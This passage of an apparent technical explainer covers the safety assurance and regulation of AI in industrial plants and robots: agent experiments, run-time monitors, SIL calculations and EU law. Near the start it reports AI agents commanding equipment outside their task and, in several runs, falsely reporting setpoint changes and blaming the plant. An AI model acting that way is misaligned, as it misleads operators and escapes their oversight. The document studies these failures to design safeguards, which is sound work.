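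The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received: 15 were for a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one exceeded the limit on a single step. The refusal rate was this high partly because Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could use. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's notes recommend adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint. The agents were therefore applying relevant knowledge, but it led them to equipment outside their task.

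The layer could not prevent false reports, because it checked only commands. In at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes that had not happened. In one of these runs, an agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. When readings twice showed that the setpoint had not moved, its messages attributed this to a problem in the plant. An operator relying on those messages might have looked for a fault in working equipment.

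In the simulated plant that Vyas and Mercangöz built, some actions made a fault worse. When a drum was leaking, an agent with no check on its actions lowered the drum's level setpoint. As a result, the plant drew liquid out faster and stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46.

### Robots that follow instructions

Robotic foundation models generate a robot's movements from camera images and often a written instruction, such as "put the bracket in the left tray". According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a model that misreads an instruction or detects an object that isn't there could send a robot arm into a person's workspace. Standards for industrial robots require measures such as force limits, speed monitoring and safety-rated stops. But *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) points out that stopping a robot midway through an action can create new risks, and that a humanoid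 robot may fall over if it loses power.

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), the broadest survey of these models, rates 324 of them against 149 criteria for industrial use. The criteria fall into eleven groups, including adaptability, safety and compliance, collaboration with people, robustness and real-time performance. Some apply to the model and others to the system around it. One safety criterion, for example, concerns alignment with industrial standards.

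The highest-rated model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the 149 criteria, only one of which was in the safety group. Only 11 of the 324 models (3.4%) met any safety criterion, while 49% met the criterion for handling several kinds of task. Although 81% of the papers contained material relevant to real-time reaction to hazards, only one model met that criterion.

Kube and colleagues assessed published papers rather than testing robots. They used a language model, GPT-5.1, to check the paper describing each robot model against one criterion at a time, with instructions to answer "no" if the evidence was unclear. On three papers that an expert also rated, it missed 23% of the criteria that the expert considered met, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher. A research paper may also not mention the emergency stop on the robot used. The survey therefore measures published evidence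 of readiness, and a low score does not mean that a robot is dangerous. But these papers would give a factory very little evidence for a safety case.

### Government guidance

The guidance that CISA and its partners issued in December 2025 advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Its reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information.

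The guidance says language models typically belong on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant, while smaller predictive models run closer to the equipment. It recommends sending data out to AI systems without giving them lasting access to the plant, keeping a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and limiting active control by AI when no person is involved. It also notes that human oversight has limits, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

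Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom followed this in spring 2026 with guidance specifically about agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), led by the Australian cyber security centre. CISA's announcement (2026) named the risks of privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than it should have, emergent behaviours and unclear accountability. According to a summary, *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access to critical systems. The reactor's agent could probably still propose maintenance dates for a planner to approve, but drafting recipes for a reaction that can run away is much harder to call low-risk.

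### Do broad models handle rare situations better?

There is a good argument for breadth. The estimator's training data included only 12 batches with a partly blocked cooling jacket, whereas a language model may have learned from a large amount of text about blocked heat exchangers. It can also read the manual and use an operator's remark that the pump sounds odd, which the estimator cannot receive. Narrow automation also has drawbacks. Kube and colleagues note that conventional robots are often impractical for factories that make many products in small numbers, because each change takes expert work. Each change can also introduce a mistake in the specification.

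The best experimental support comes from the simulated chemical plant, where the agents prevented many stops, including some caused by two or three faults at once. But the experiment compared the agents with no intervention, not with a narrow controller or a trained operator. In eight of the 20 scenarios, the main remedy was to start a standby pump, which a few lines of ordinary logic can do.

Vyas and Mercangöz compared general models with a rule-based program at diagnosing the faults. The program ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15, and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18. All three included a true fault among their top three suggestions in every scenario. This suggests that GPT-5 mini is better than the other two at ranking faults, although 20 scenarios are too few to be confident about how much better.

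Joo and Kim's results suggest that knowledge of the particular plant matters more than broad knowledge. Before the live runs, they tested four models on nine tasks based on the plant's records, each with a tempting wrong interpretation. Adding about 45,000 characters of notes on the plant raised the share of trials that avoided the wrong interpretation from 61% to 80%. The smallest model (9 billion parameters) scored higher overall with the notes than the largest (about 750 billion) did without them.

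The improvement came mainly where the notes contained the answer. In three such tasks, the share rose by 45 to 70 percentage points. Two diagnosis tasks were based on past incidents that the notes did not cover. The share rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. The models' general knowledge did not make up for the missing plant history. Rare failures often depend on local details, such as the unlocked test lever at Buncefield.

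On this evidence, general-purpose components are most promising for diagnosis and advice, where a person or another check can reject a bad suggestion. For a safety function, being better than a narrow component is not enough. If a narrow model handled 50% of unfamiliar faults and a general one handled 90%, the general model's failure probability of 0.1 would still only just reach the bottom of SIL 1.

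### Making a general model act as a narrow component

Engineers can restrict what the agent reads, what it can output and which tools it can use. Separate software that the model cannot change has to enforce these limits, because the model may fail to follow an instruction to "only schedule maintenance".

Using a second language model as the check is also risky, because the two may make the same mistakes. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation, with no check, agents using the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 plant stops. Calling the same model again to judge each action increased this to 15, while a configuration with rule-based checks reduced it to 7. For the three more capable models, the choice of check made much less difference. Rule-based checks catch only what their rules cover. In a separate test, they blocked 12 of 20 proposals that were meant to be inadmissible.

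One way to check whether the restrictions are sufficient is to assume that the model always chooses the worst output they permit. Suppose the agent can only propose a date for each job on a fixed list, and separate software rejects any date that would leave more than 14 months between tests of the trip. The worst choice is to wait 14 months every time. The trip's average probability of failure on demand would then be 0.0051, a risk reduction factor of about 196, which meets the required 150. The claim that the trip meets this requirement therefore doesn't depend on what else the model can do, whether it has read a misleading log entry, or whether the supplier has replaced it.

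The same approach is much harder to apply to recipes. Each ingredient and temperature could be within its permitted range and the combination could still be dangerous. Unless engineers can define which combinations are safe, the recipe agent remains a general-purpose component, and each recipe needs an independent review.

To support a claim that the agent works as a narrow component, the company would need a complete list of the ways the agent's output can affect the plant. The list must include messages to operators, since a false report can lead a person to do something dangerous that the separate software would have blocked. Status messages could come directly from the control system's log rather than from the agent. Model checking could show that the separate software passes only permitted commands, and tests could confirm that the agent has no other access.

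The company would also need to know how often the software has to refuse a command. Joo and Kim's layer refused an average of 1.8 commands per run, or about 650 a year at one run a day. Many of those commands may have been harmless, but if even two a year were dangerous, the demands on the layer would exceed the limit of one a year for a low-demand safety function.

Restricting inputs is a harder trade-off. If the agent receives only numbers and codes from approved sources, nobody can hide an instruction in a log entry, but the agent also can't read the operator's remark about the pump. With a dozen numbers as input and five permitted actions as output, the company could probably train a narrow model for the same job. That model would be easier to test and much faster than the language models in the simulated plant, which took between 8 seconds and nearly 7 minutes per decision, including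 any checks.

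## Can a conventional safety function make up for what is unknown about a learning component?

Industry most often lets the learning component optimise the process and relies on a simpler, separately assured function to keep the process within limits. ENEOS kept its alarms and interlocks active as a backup to the learned controller, and the example reactor relies on its high-temperature trip.

The same arrangement can protect against human failure. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in May 2016. As the aircraft dived, an automatic system detected the coming collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The system acted only on where the aircraft was heading, so it needed no information about why the pilot had stopped responding.

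This independence makes the approach attractive for learned controllers. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the protective mechanism does not become harder to verify when the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when that controller changes.

### Back-ups, limits and voting

ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes three ways to build such protection, one of which is to switch to a back-up. A monitor looks for abnormal inputs, outputs or internal states in the learned component, and if it finds any, it hands control to a conventional controller or turns the power off. The monitor has to act while the system can still reach a safe state, because a hot or heavy system does not respond at once.

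Another is supervision, which leaves the learned component in control but restricts its outputs, for example by keeping the reactor's setpoint between 56 °C and 66 °C. Limits that are too tight cancel the benefit of learning. If the permitted range were 61.9 °C to 62.1 °C, a fixed setpoint would work about as well. Fixed limits also don't prevent dangerous sequences of permitted values.

The last is redundancy, in which several learned components vote. Egawa and Mariani reserve it for cases where engineers have neither a back-up nor known limits. If three networks are each wrong on 1% of inputs and their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on about 0.03%. If a tenth of each network's errors are common to all three, this rises to about 0.12%. Using different training data, development teams and sensors can reduce the overlap, but engineers then have to show that the overlap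 has been reduced.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

The best-known form of back-up switching is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper (cited in Crenshaw, 2008). It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler verified controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

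The decision module needs to know which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as the states from which the back-up controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. A car one metre from a wall at 100 km/h has not yet hit anything, but its state is not recoverable. With brakes that slow it by 8 m/s², the car needs this much room:

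distance = speed² / (2 × 8)

At 20 m/s that is 25 metres. The module has to switch earlier, because the unverified controller could accelerate the car as hard as possible until the next check. If checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², it could travel another 2 metres and gain 0.3 m/s in that time. The module should therefore switch at about 28 metres.

The reactor's boundary depends on temperature and on how much material has yet to react. Suppose a normal batch releases 80 kilowatts at 66 °C, the heat release doubles with every 10 °C, and emergency cooling removes 200 kilowatts. Recovery is possible while:

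80 × *m* × 2^((*T* − 66)/10) < 200

Here *T* is the temperature and *m* is the amount of unreacted material, relative to a normal batch.

| Unreacted material (*m*) | Recoverable up to |
|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 79.2 °C |
| 1.5 | 73.4 °C |
| 2 | 69.2 °C |

The trip at 75 °C works for a normal batch but acts too late for one with 50% more unreacted material. A setpoint controller could produce such a batch by running the early hours cold. A decision module that used both temperature and the amount of unreacted material would avoid this problem. But the plant's only continuous measure of unreacted material comes from the concentration estimator, so the conventional safety function would then depend on a neural network. A simpler alternative is a rule that limits how long a batch may stay cold.

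For more complicated systems, engineers compute a region that provably lies inside the recoverable one, or have the decision module simulate the back-up's response before each decision. A precomputed region is often much smaller than the recoverable region, so the back-up takes over more often than necessary. Simulation avoids some of these unnecessary takeovers but has to finish before the decision is due. Both methods depend on a model of the system.

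Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested how much that dependence matters. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while they injected faults that reversed the main controller's steering. The decision module looked one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the safety calculation, the robot strayed at most 0.98 metres from its path.

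The real robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres with the same look-ahead. A look-ahead of ten steps had been enough in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, but it still allowed three violations on the real robot. Fifteen steps kept the robot within 0.7 metres in every configuration. The proof applied to the equations, and Jäger and colleagues found the margin for the real robot by testing.

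### How often does the controller call on the trip?

Under the earlier assumptions, the trip's average probability of failure on demand is 0.0044. If the setpoint controller causes 0.1 demands a year, and nothing else causes any, the expected rate of hazardous events is 0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.00044 a year. If the controller causes one demand a year, the expected rate is ten times as high.

Above one demand a year, the function is in high-demand mode and this multiplication no longer applies. At 100 demands a year it would give 0.44 events a year, which is impossible, because the trip itself suffers a dangerous failure only once in 114 years. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, gives a formula for a single trip that covers the transition:

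events per year = *λ* × (1 − e^(−*DT*/2))

*λ* is the trip's dangerous failure rate (0.00876 a year), *D* is the number of demands a year and *T* is the time between tests in years.

| Demands a year | Simple multiplication | King's formula | Average interval by King's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.00043 | 2,300 years |
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0034 | 290 years |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.0087 | 115 years |
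| 100 | 0.44 | 0.0088 | 114 years |

Suppose the company will tolerate one burst vessel in 1,500 years. With this trip, the controller may cause no more than one demand in about six and a half years. Demonstrating that rate from operating experience, at 95% confidence, would take about 20 years without a demand, but a controller that updates nightly never runs the same version for more than a day. The safety argument therefore still relies on an assumption about how often the learning component will cause a demand.

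Under IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants (IEC, 2003), engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system, built outside the standard, fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The process-safety firm Kenexis, in a podcast introduction, calls this probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard. The rule only limits the reliability engineers may claim, so it is not evidence that a learned controller fails that rarely.

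The company could instead assume nothing about the controller and design the trip for constant demands. The trip's failure rate would then have to meet the target of one event in 1,500 years, or 0.076 dangerous failures per million hours, which is in the SIL 3 band for high demand. The present trip, at one failure per million hours, reached SIL 2 as a low-demand function but would reach only SIL 1 as a high-demand one.

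Two trips would meet the target if common causes account for 5% of failures, since the pair would fail about 0.058 times per million hours. At 12%, the value that field data suggested for shutdown valves, the pair would fail about 0.13 times per million hours and miss the target. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) note in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* that IEC 61511 in any case requires a second channel for SIL 2 in high-demand mode, though not in low-demand mode.

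They also report that the standard permits either measure for high-demand functions without explaining how to choose. The choice can change the required SIL. King describes a pressure-relief function on an oil and gas plant, with about 22 demands a year, that needed SIL 2 under the low-demand calculation but only SIL 1 under the high-demand one.

The case for a conventional safety function is strongest when the function is designed for constant demands, because it then relies on what is known about the trip rather than on what is unknown about the controller. This holds only if the trip can detect and stop every dangerous situation.

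### Hazards without a rule

The high-temperature trip protects against only one hazardous event, the vessel bursting from overheating. If the estimator reads too high and operators pump half-reacted material into the storage tank, the trip will not act, however reliable it is.

More rules can cover more hazards, but only those that someone has anticipated. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, wrote a monitor for a network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Their rule required steady, confident detection of any pedestrian within 30 metres. In 100 difficult scenarios, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed without warning in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In the other two, the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that kind of error.

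Yang and Wang propose a rule that forbids labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check the rule because it has a record of what every object is. On a road there is no such record, so the monitor would need some other way to recognise the pedestrian, and recognising pedestrians is what the network was meant to do.

### Shared sensors and late readings

The reactor's trip has its own temperature sensor. Suppose the company had saved money by letting the setpoint loop use that sensor too, and the sensor began to read 10 °C low. That single fault would make the controller heat the vessel to 76 °C while aiming for 66 °C, and it would also keep the trip from acting, because the trip's reading would be 66 °C too.

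If sensor faults of this kind occur once in two million hours, they alone would cause a hazardous event about every 228 years, ten times as often as the controller that causes 0.1 demands a year. IEC 61511 allows such sharing of sensors only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. A shared computer raises the same problem. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so its guarantee does not cover a crash of a computer that runs both controllers.

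A separate sensor can still be too slow. Temperature sensors often sit inside a protective tube, which delays the reading. With a two-minute lag, the reading is 2 °C behind when the vessel warms by 1 °C a minute, so the trip acts at a true temperature of 77 °C. If the controller learns to heat batches at 3 °C a minute to save time, the reading is 6 °C behind and the trip acts at 81 °C, when even a normal batch cannot be recovered. The trip's failure probability would be unchanged, because it would still be working as designed.

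### A robot that falls when the power goes off

Most industrial machines become safe when they lose power, but a two-legged robot falls over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional safety system built around such a robot at Siemens to find out how far existing methods apply.

A Unitree G1 humanoid carried small cubes between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell with a light curtain guarding the open side. When someone broke the beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent a wireless command, and the robot's own software had to bring the robot to a balanced standstill. The robot also had to stop if it lost the wireless signal.

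Ding and colleagues compared this with a standard Siemens emergency stop, in which two switches cut the power. That system has an estimated 0.007 dangerous failures per million hours, well within the SIL 3 limit. The humanoid cell can use the same kinds of sensor and safety controller, and engineers can assess those parts in the usual way. But the robot's balancing software takes the place of the two switches. Nobody has established a failure rate for this software, and it runs on an ordinary computer that is not rated for safety.

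| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Safety controller reads the signal and decides | 19–50 ms |
| Wireless command | 30–39 ms, at most 192 ms |
| Robot receives the command | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced stop | 300–1,000 ms |

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case time of about 1.1 seconds, which matches a wireless delay of 39 ms. If the delay reaches 192 ms, the most the system allows before it declares the signal lost, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds. A person walking at the standard speed of 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them.

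In 12 trials the team cut communication in four different ways, and the robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds each time. This result is encouraging for a prototype, but at 95% confidence it is compatible with a robot that falls in up to 22% of such stops. A robot with one foot in the air also generally has to finish its step before it can stop, and halting too abruptly can itself cause a fall.

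A machine with no safe stopped state can still have this kind of protection. An F-16 can't stop in mid-air, so its collision-avoidance system flies a recovery manoeuvre instead. The humanoid lacks a back-up that engineers have assured separately from the software it guards against. Ding and colleagues mention a learned monitor that predicts whether the robot can still stop safely, but this monitor is another trained model, and its output is a probability.

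### What remains unknown about the controller

Two good trips on the reactor can support the claim that overheating will burst the vessel less than once in 1,500 years, whatever setpoints the controller chooses. This claim holds only if the batch does not contain too much unreacted material, the temperature does not rise too fast, and the trips do not share a sensor with the controller. The controller can violate the first two conditions through its choice of setpoints, so the plant needs further fixed limits to enforce them.

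Even then, the claim covers only the vessel and one hazard. Hobbs and colleagues intend run time assurance to add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. The controller might still ruin batches or wear out equipment, and it might be dangerous in a plant with different protection.

Good operation with a limit in place is also poor evidence that the limit can be relaxed. Suppose software changes any setpoint above 66 °C to 66 °C, and the controller's reward does not count these corrections. A setpoint of 70 °C then earns the same reward as one of 66 °C, so training does not discourage it. The plant could run well for years with a controller that would overheat the vessel if the limit were removed. Engineers can detect this by recording the setpoints the controller outputs, before correction, as well as what the plant does.

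Such a record would show how often the controller commands a dangerous temperature, but not why. The trip opens the same relay whether the cause is a faulty reading, a gap in the training data, or a policy that has learned that hotter batches earn more reward.

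## What do standards and law require of each kind?

IEC 61508 gives little guidance to a company that wants to use a neural network in its reactor's protection. The 2010 edition treats artificial intelligence as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. Engineers who use it anyway must justify the choice. The third edition is still in development. Some other functional safety standards forbid AI, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that comes closest to providing the missing guidance.

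### Classes and usage levels

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. It classifies AI by how well engineers can assure the technology and how close the technology is to a safety function, but presents this classification only as an example.

Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. This class can include models learned from data. If the concentration estimator were a simple formula with four learned coefficients, an engineer could check each coefficient against the chemistry and then treat the formula like other software. Class II technology needs methods beyond the existing standards, and engineers can identify them. Nobody yet knows of methods that would be sufficient for Class III. One component can contain several classes. The library code that does a network's arithmetic may be Class I, while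 the trained network is Class II or III.

The usage level describes the AI's role:

| Level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional methods | No adequate methods known | No |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, without automated decisions (for example, diagnostics) | Existing standards | Additional methods | No adequate methods known | No |
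| B1 | Only helps develop a safety-related system; the resulting function can make automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional methods | No adequate methods known | No |
| B2 | Only helps develop such a system; the resulting function cannot make automated decisions | Existing standards | Additional methods | No adequate methods known | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | Additional methods | No adequate methods known | No |
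| D | Outside the safety function, and segregated and controlled so that it cannot affect it | Existing risk-reduction concepts | Existing risk-reduction concepts | Existing risk-reduction concepts | Possible |

For Class II, engineers work through three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from it, and running the model on new inputs. At each stage they choose the properties they need, methods for achieving them, and criteria for accepting the result. For the estimator, they might require correct sampling times in the first stage, a maximum error for batches with a blocked jacket in the second, and an alarm for unfamiliar readings in the third. Together, the criteria must support an argument that the risk is tolerable, judged as it would be for any other technology.

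The boundary between Classes II and III depends on what engineers currently know how to do. The report dates from 2024, and a network that was Class III then could become Class II as verification methods improve.

The table allows systems to learn in service only at level D. A later passage in TR 5469 is less strict and advises very careful consideration before using such systems at levels A to C.

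The reactor's setpoint controller fits the report's example of Level C, which is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The controller does this whenever it runs hotter batches. At Level C, the company would have to freeze the controller. To claim Level D instead, the company would have to show that the controller cannot affect the trip's protection. Trips designed for constant demands, together with fixed limits on the heating rate and the amount of unreacted material, would support that claim.

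ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements for an assessor to check, although it ranks below a full international standard.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding law. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers must show that a machine meets the regulation's safety requirements before they sell it, or before they use it if they built it for themselves.

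For most machines, manufacturers carry out this assessment on their own. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts, and the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) summarise how they differ. Products in Part A always need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess them. Manufacturers can assess products in Part B on their own only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has recognised for this purpose.

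Part A includes safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It also includes machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the embedded system, as the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) confirm. Part B includes protective devices that detect people and ordinary logic units for safety functions.

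Other duties apply even when no notified body is involved. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer has to assess foreseeable hazards from any intended evolution of its behaviour. For the setpoint controller, this means assessing what it might learn to do as well as how it behaves on delivery. The Machinery Regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules, by an operator or the machine, that could lead to a hazardous situation. This explicitly includes changes made during the machine's learning phase.

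Self-evolving control systems must also not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, which must be kept for a year.

If a component learns every night, assessors could check fixed limits that no update can alter, instead of checking each new version. This approach fits the Regulation's wording well, provided that the limits are safe.

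A change that the manufacturer did not plan is a "substantial modification" if it creates or increases a risk and makes certain new protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change has to assess the machine's conformity again. Planned learning does not fit this definition, so the original risk assessment has to cover it.

### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". If the term covers only components that learn in service, few current products will need a notified body on this ground. If it also covers networks that finished learning before installation, almost every neural network that performs a safety function will need one.

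The testing and certification company Intertek (2025) favours the broader reading. It argues that the Regulation applies to systems based on their capacity for adaptive behaviour, regardless of when they learned it, and Intertek explicitly includes reinforcement-learning systems that engineers have frozen. This reading may be correct, but Intertek stands to gain from it because it sells assessments of AI systems and machinery.

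Intertek's argument is weak where it treats a frozen network's ability to respond to patterns that were not in its training data as a form of evolved behaviour. A PID controller, which nobody calls self-evolving, also responds to combinations of temperature and accumulated error that no one has tested.

The Regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, provide better support. Recital 54 justifies the strict procedure by citing characteristics such as "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen network can be just as opaque and dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning.

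The ordinary meaning of the words supports the narrower reading, because a component whose parameters never change does not evolve. Most of the Regulation's references to evolution also concern a machine's life after sale. For example, the required risk assessment covers hazards that might arise during the machine's lifecycle from an intended evolution of its behaviour.

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have put all software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems, on the list for third-party assessment. The final text replaced this with the phrase about self-evolving behaviour. Lawmakers clearly wanted to exclude some software, but they may have meant only conventional software.

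Both sides can cite recital 55, which exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first condition because it cannot learn once it is installed. But it arguably fails the second, because nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense. The exemption fits conventional software and does not fit learning components, but it is unclear whether it covers frozen networks.

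Official guidance has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which tracks the Commission's forthcoming guide, reported on 11 November 2026 that four topics had been published, but that the group drafting the text on AI safety functions had not yet fully agreed on it. Even the finished guide will not be binding. The notified bodies have published recommendations on both AI entries in Part A, but these do not define the term either. IBF Solutions' *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI regulations* reports that several industry groups have asked the Commission to postpone the AI and cybersecurity provisions.

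The rule's wording seems to fit the narrower reading somewhat more naturally, but the stated reasons for the rule support the broader one. A manufacturer that needs certainty by January should plan to use a notified body. Doing so unnecessarily would waste time and money, but if the manufacturer skips it and the broader reading prevails, its product may not lawfully be on the market.

The dispute may make little difference at first for some products. A camera network that detects people near a robot is probably a Part B protective device even if it isn't self-evolving, so its manufacturer would need a notified body on either reading until harmonised standards cover all the requirements that apply to it.

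### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much clearer about frozen networks. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and, for "explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Such a system "may" adapt after deployment but doesn't have to, so the definition includes frozen networks.

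The Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the trip and the PID controller are not AI systems. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines also exclude basic data processing, classical heuristics, some established optimisation methods and simple predictors. A concentration estimator that always returned the average of past batches would therefore fall outside the Act, but the reactor's neural network would not.

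An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product requires third-party assessment. High-risk systems must meet several requirements, including ones on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the EU's AI Act. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A laws. For products under Section B laws, the Act still determines which systems are high-risk, but the detailed requirements come from the law for that sector.

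The Commission must therefore add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by the lawmakers. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in products take effect. The Omnibus pushed that date back by a year.

The argument for the move is that it avoids duplicate assessments. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, gives the examples of an anti-collision device and a vision system that detects people. Previously, a manufacturer might have had to assess the AI component under one law and the complete machine under another. Now, in principle, one assessment under the Machinery Regulation will be enough.

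Trade unions objected to the change. The risk for workers is that lawmakers have replaced existing requirements with ones that have not yet been written. The Omnibus limits this risk by requiring a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but EUROGIP cautions that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain and how they adapt the requirements to machines.

The Omnibus also revised the definition of "safety component". A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. According to the recitals, systems intended solely for functions such as performance optimisation or convenience do not qualify.

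This narrows only part of the definition, because a component still qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the Omnibus, apply both parts of the definition to household heating. AI that optimises combustion in a gas appliance has no safety function, but it is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire, an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating to save energy is not a safety component if its failure would just leave the house cold or increase the bill.

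The reactor's setpoint controller resembles the combustion optimiser. Whether its failure endangers anyone depends partly on the rest of the plant. The draft guidelines require more than a theoretical possibility of danger, and they require consequences to be judged in the context of the product. A well-assured trip could therefore affect the controller's legal classification as well as the physical risk. The guidelines do not specify how reliable such protection would have to be. Ahmadi and Haas (2026) point out that they also create no new obligations.

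The reactor might also fall under EU rules on pressure equipment, which remain in Section A. If the controller counted as a safety component of pressure equipment that needs third-party assessment, the AI Act's requirements would apply to it directly, despite the change for machinery.

### Britain and the United States

Neither Great Britain nor the United States has a comparable legal category for self-evolving machinery. The Machinery Regulation and the Omnibus do not apply in Great Britain, where machinery law still largely follows the older EU directive. Employers there also have a general duty to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable, whether their equipment uses a neural network or a relay. Northern Ireland follows the EU's machinery rules.

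In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires plants that hold certain hazardous chemicals above set quantities to analyse their process hazards. They must also have written procedures for managing changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures, except like-for-like replacements. A nightly update to the setpoint controller could reasonably count as such a change. If so, the plant would have to review each update or define in advance which updates its approval covers. CISA's advice against using language models for safety decisions is not binding.

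### Classifying the reactor's components

The table assumes that the whole installation counts as machinery. Some entries depend on how the plant uses the component, and the classes are judgements rather than official rulings.

| Component | ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature trip | Contains no AI to classify | Performs a safety function; not self-evolving | Not an AI system |
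| PID temperature controller | Contains no AI to classify | General requirements for control systems | Not an AI system |
| Concentration estimator | Level C, or A2 if the plant relies on it as a safeguard; probably Class II | The dispute over frozen models matters if it ensures a safety function | AI system; a safety component if a wrong estimate could endanger people |
| Setpoint controller | Level C, which excludes learning in service, unless the company can justify Level D | Self-evolving, but does not ensure a safety function, so outside Part A | AI system; a safety component if its failure could endanger people |
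| Recipe and maintenance agent | Level C, or B1 if it writes the trip's program; probably Class III | Outside Part A unless it ensures a safety function; frozen-model dispute applies | AI system; may have a safety function if its job includes identifying when safety equipment needs maintenance |

Being a safety component does not by itself make a system high-risk under the AI Act, because the product must also require third-party assessment.

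The Machinery Regulation reserves its strictest procedure for components on which people's protection directly depends. The setpoint controller does not fall under it, even though it is the only component that everyone would call self-evolving, because its purpose is to make more product with less steam. The Regulation leaves the manufacturer to assess the hazards that such an optimiser can create. The frozen estimator could need assessment by a notified body if the company relied on it to prevent the release of half-reacted material.

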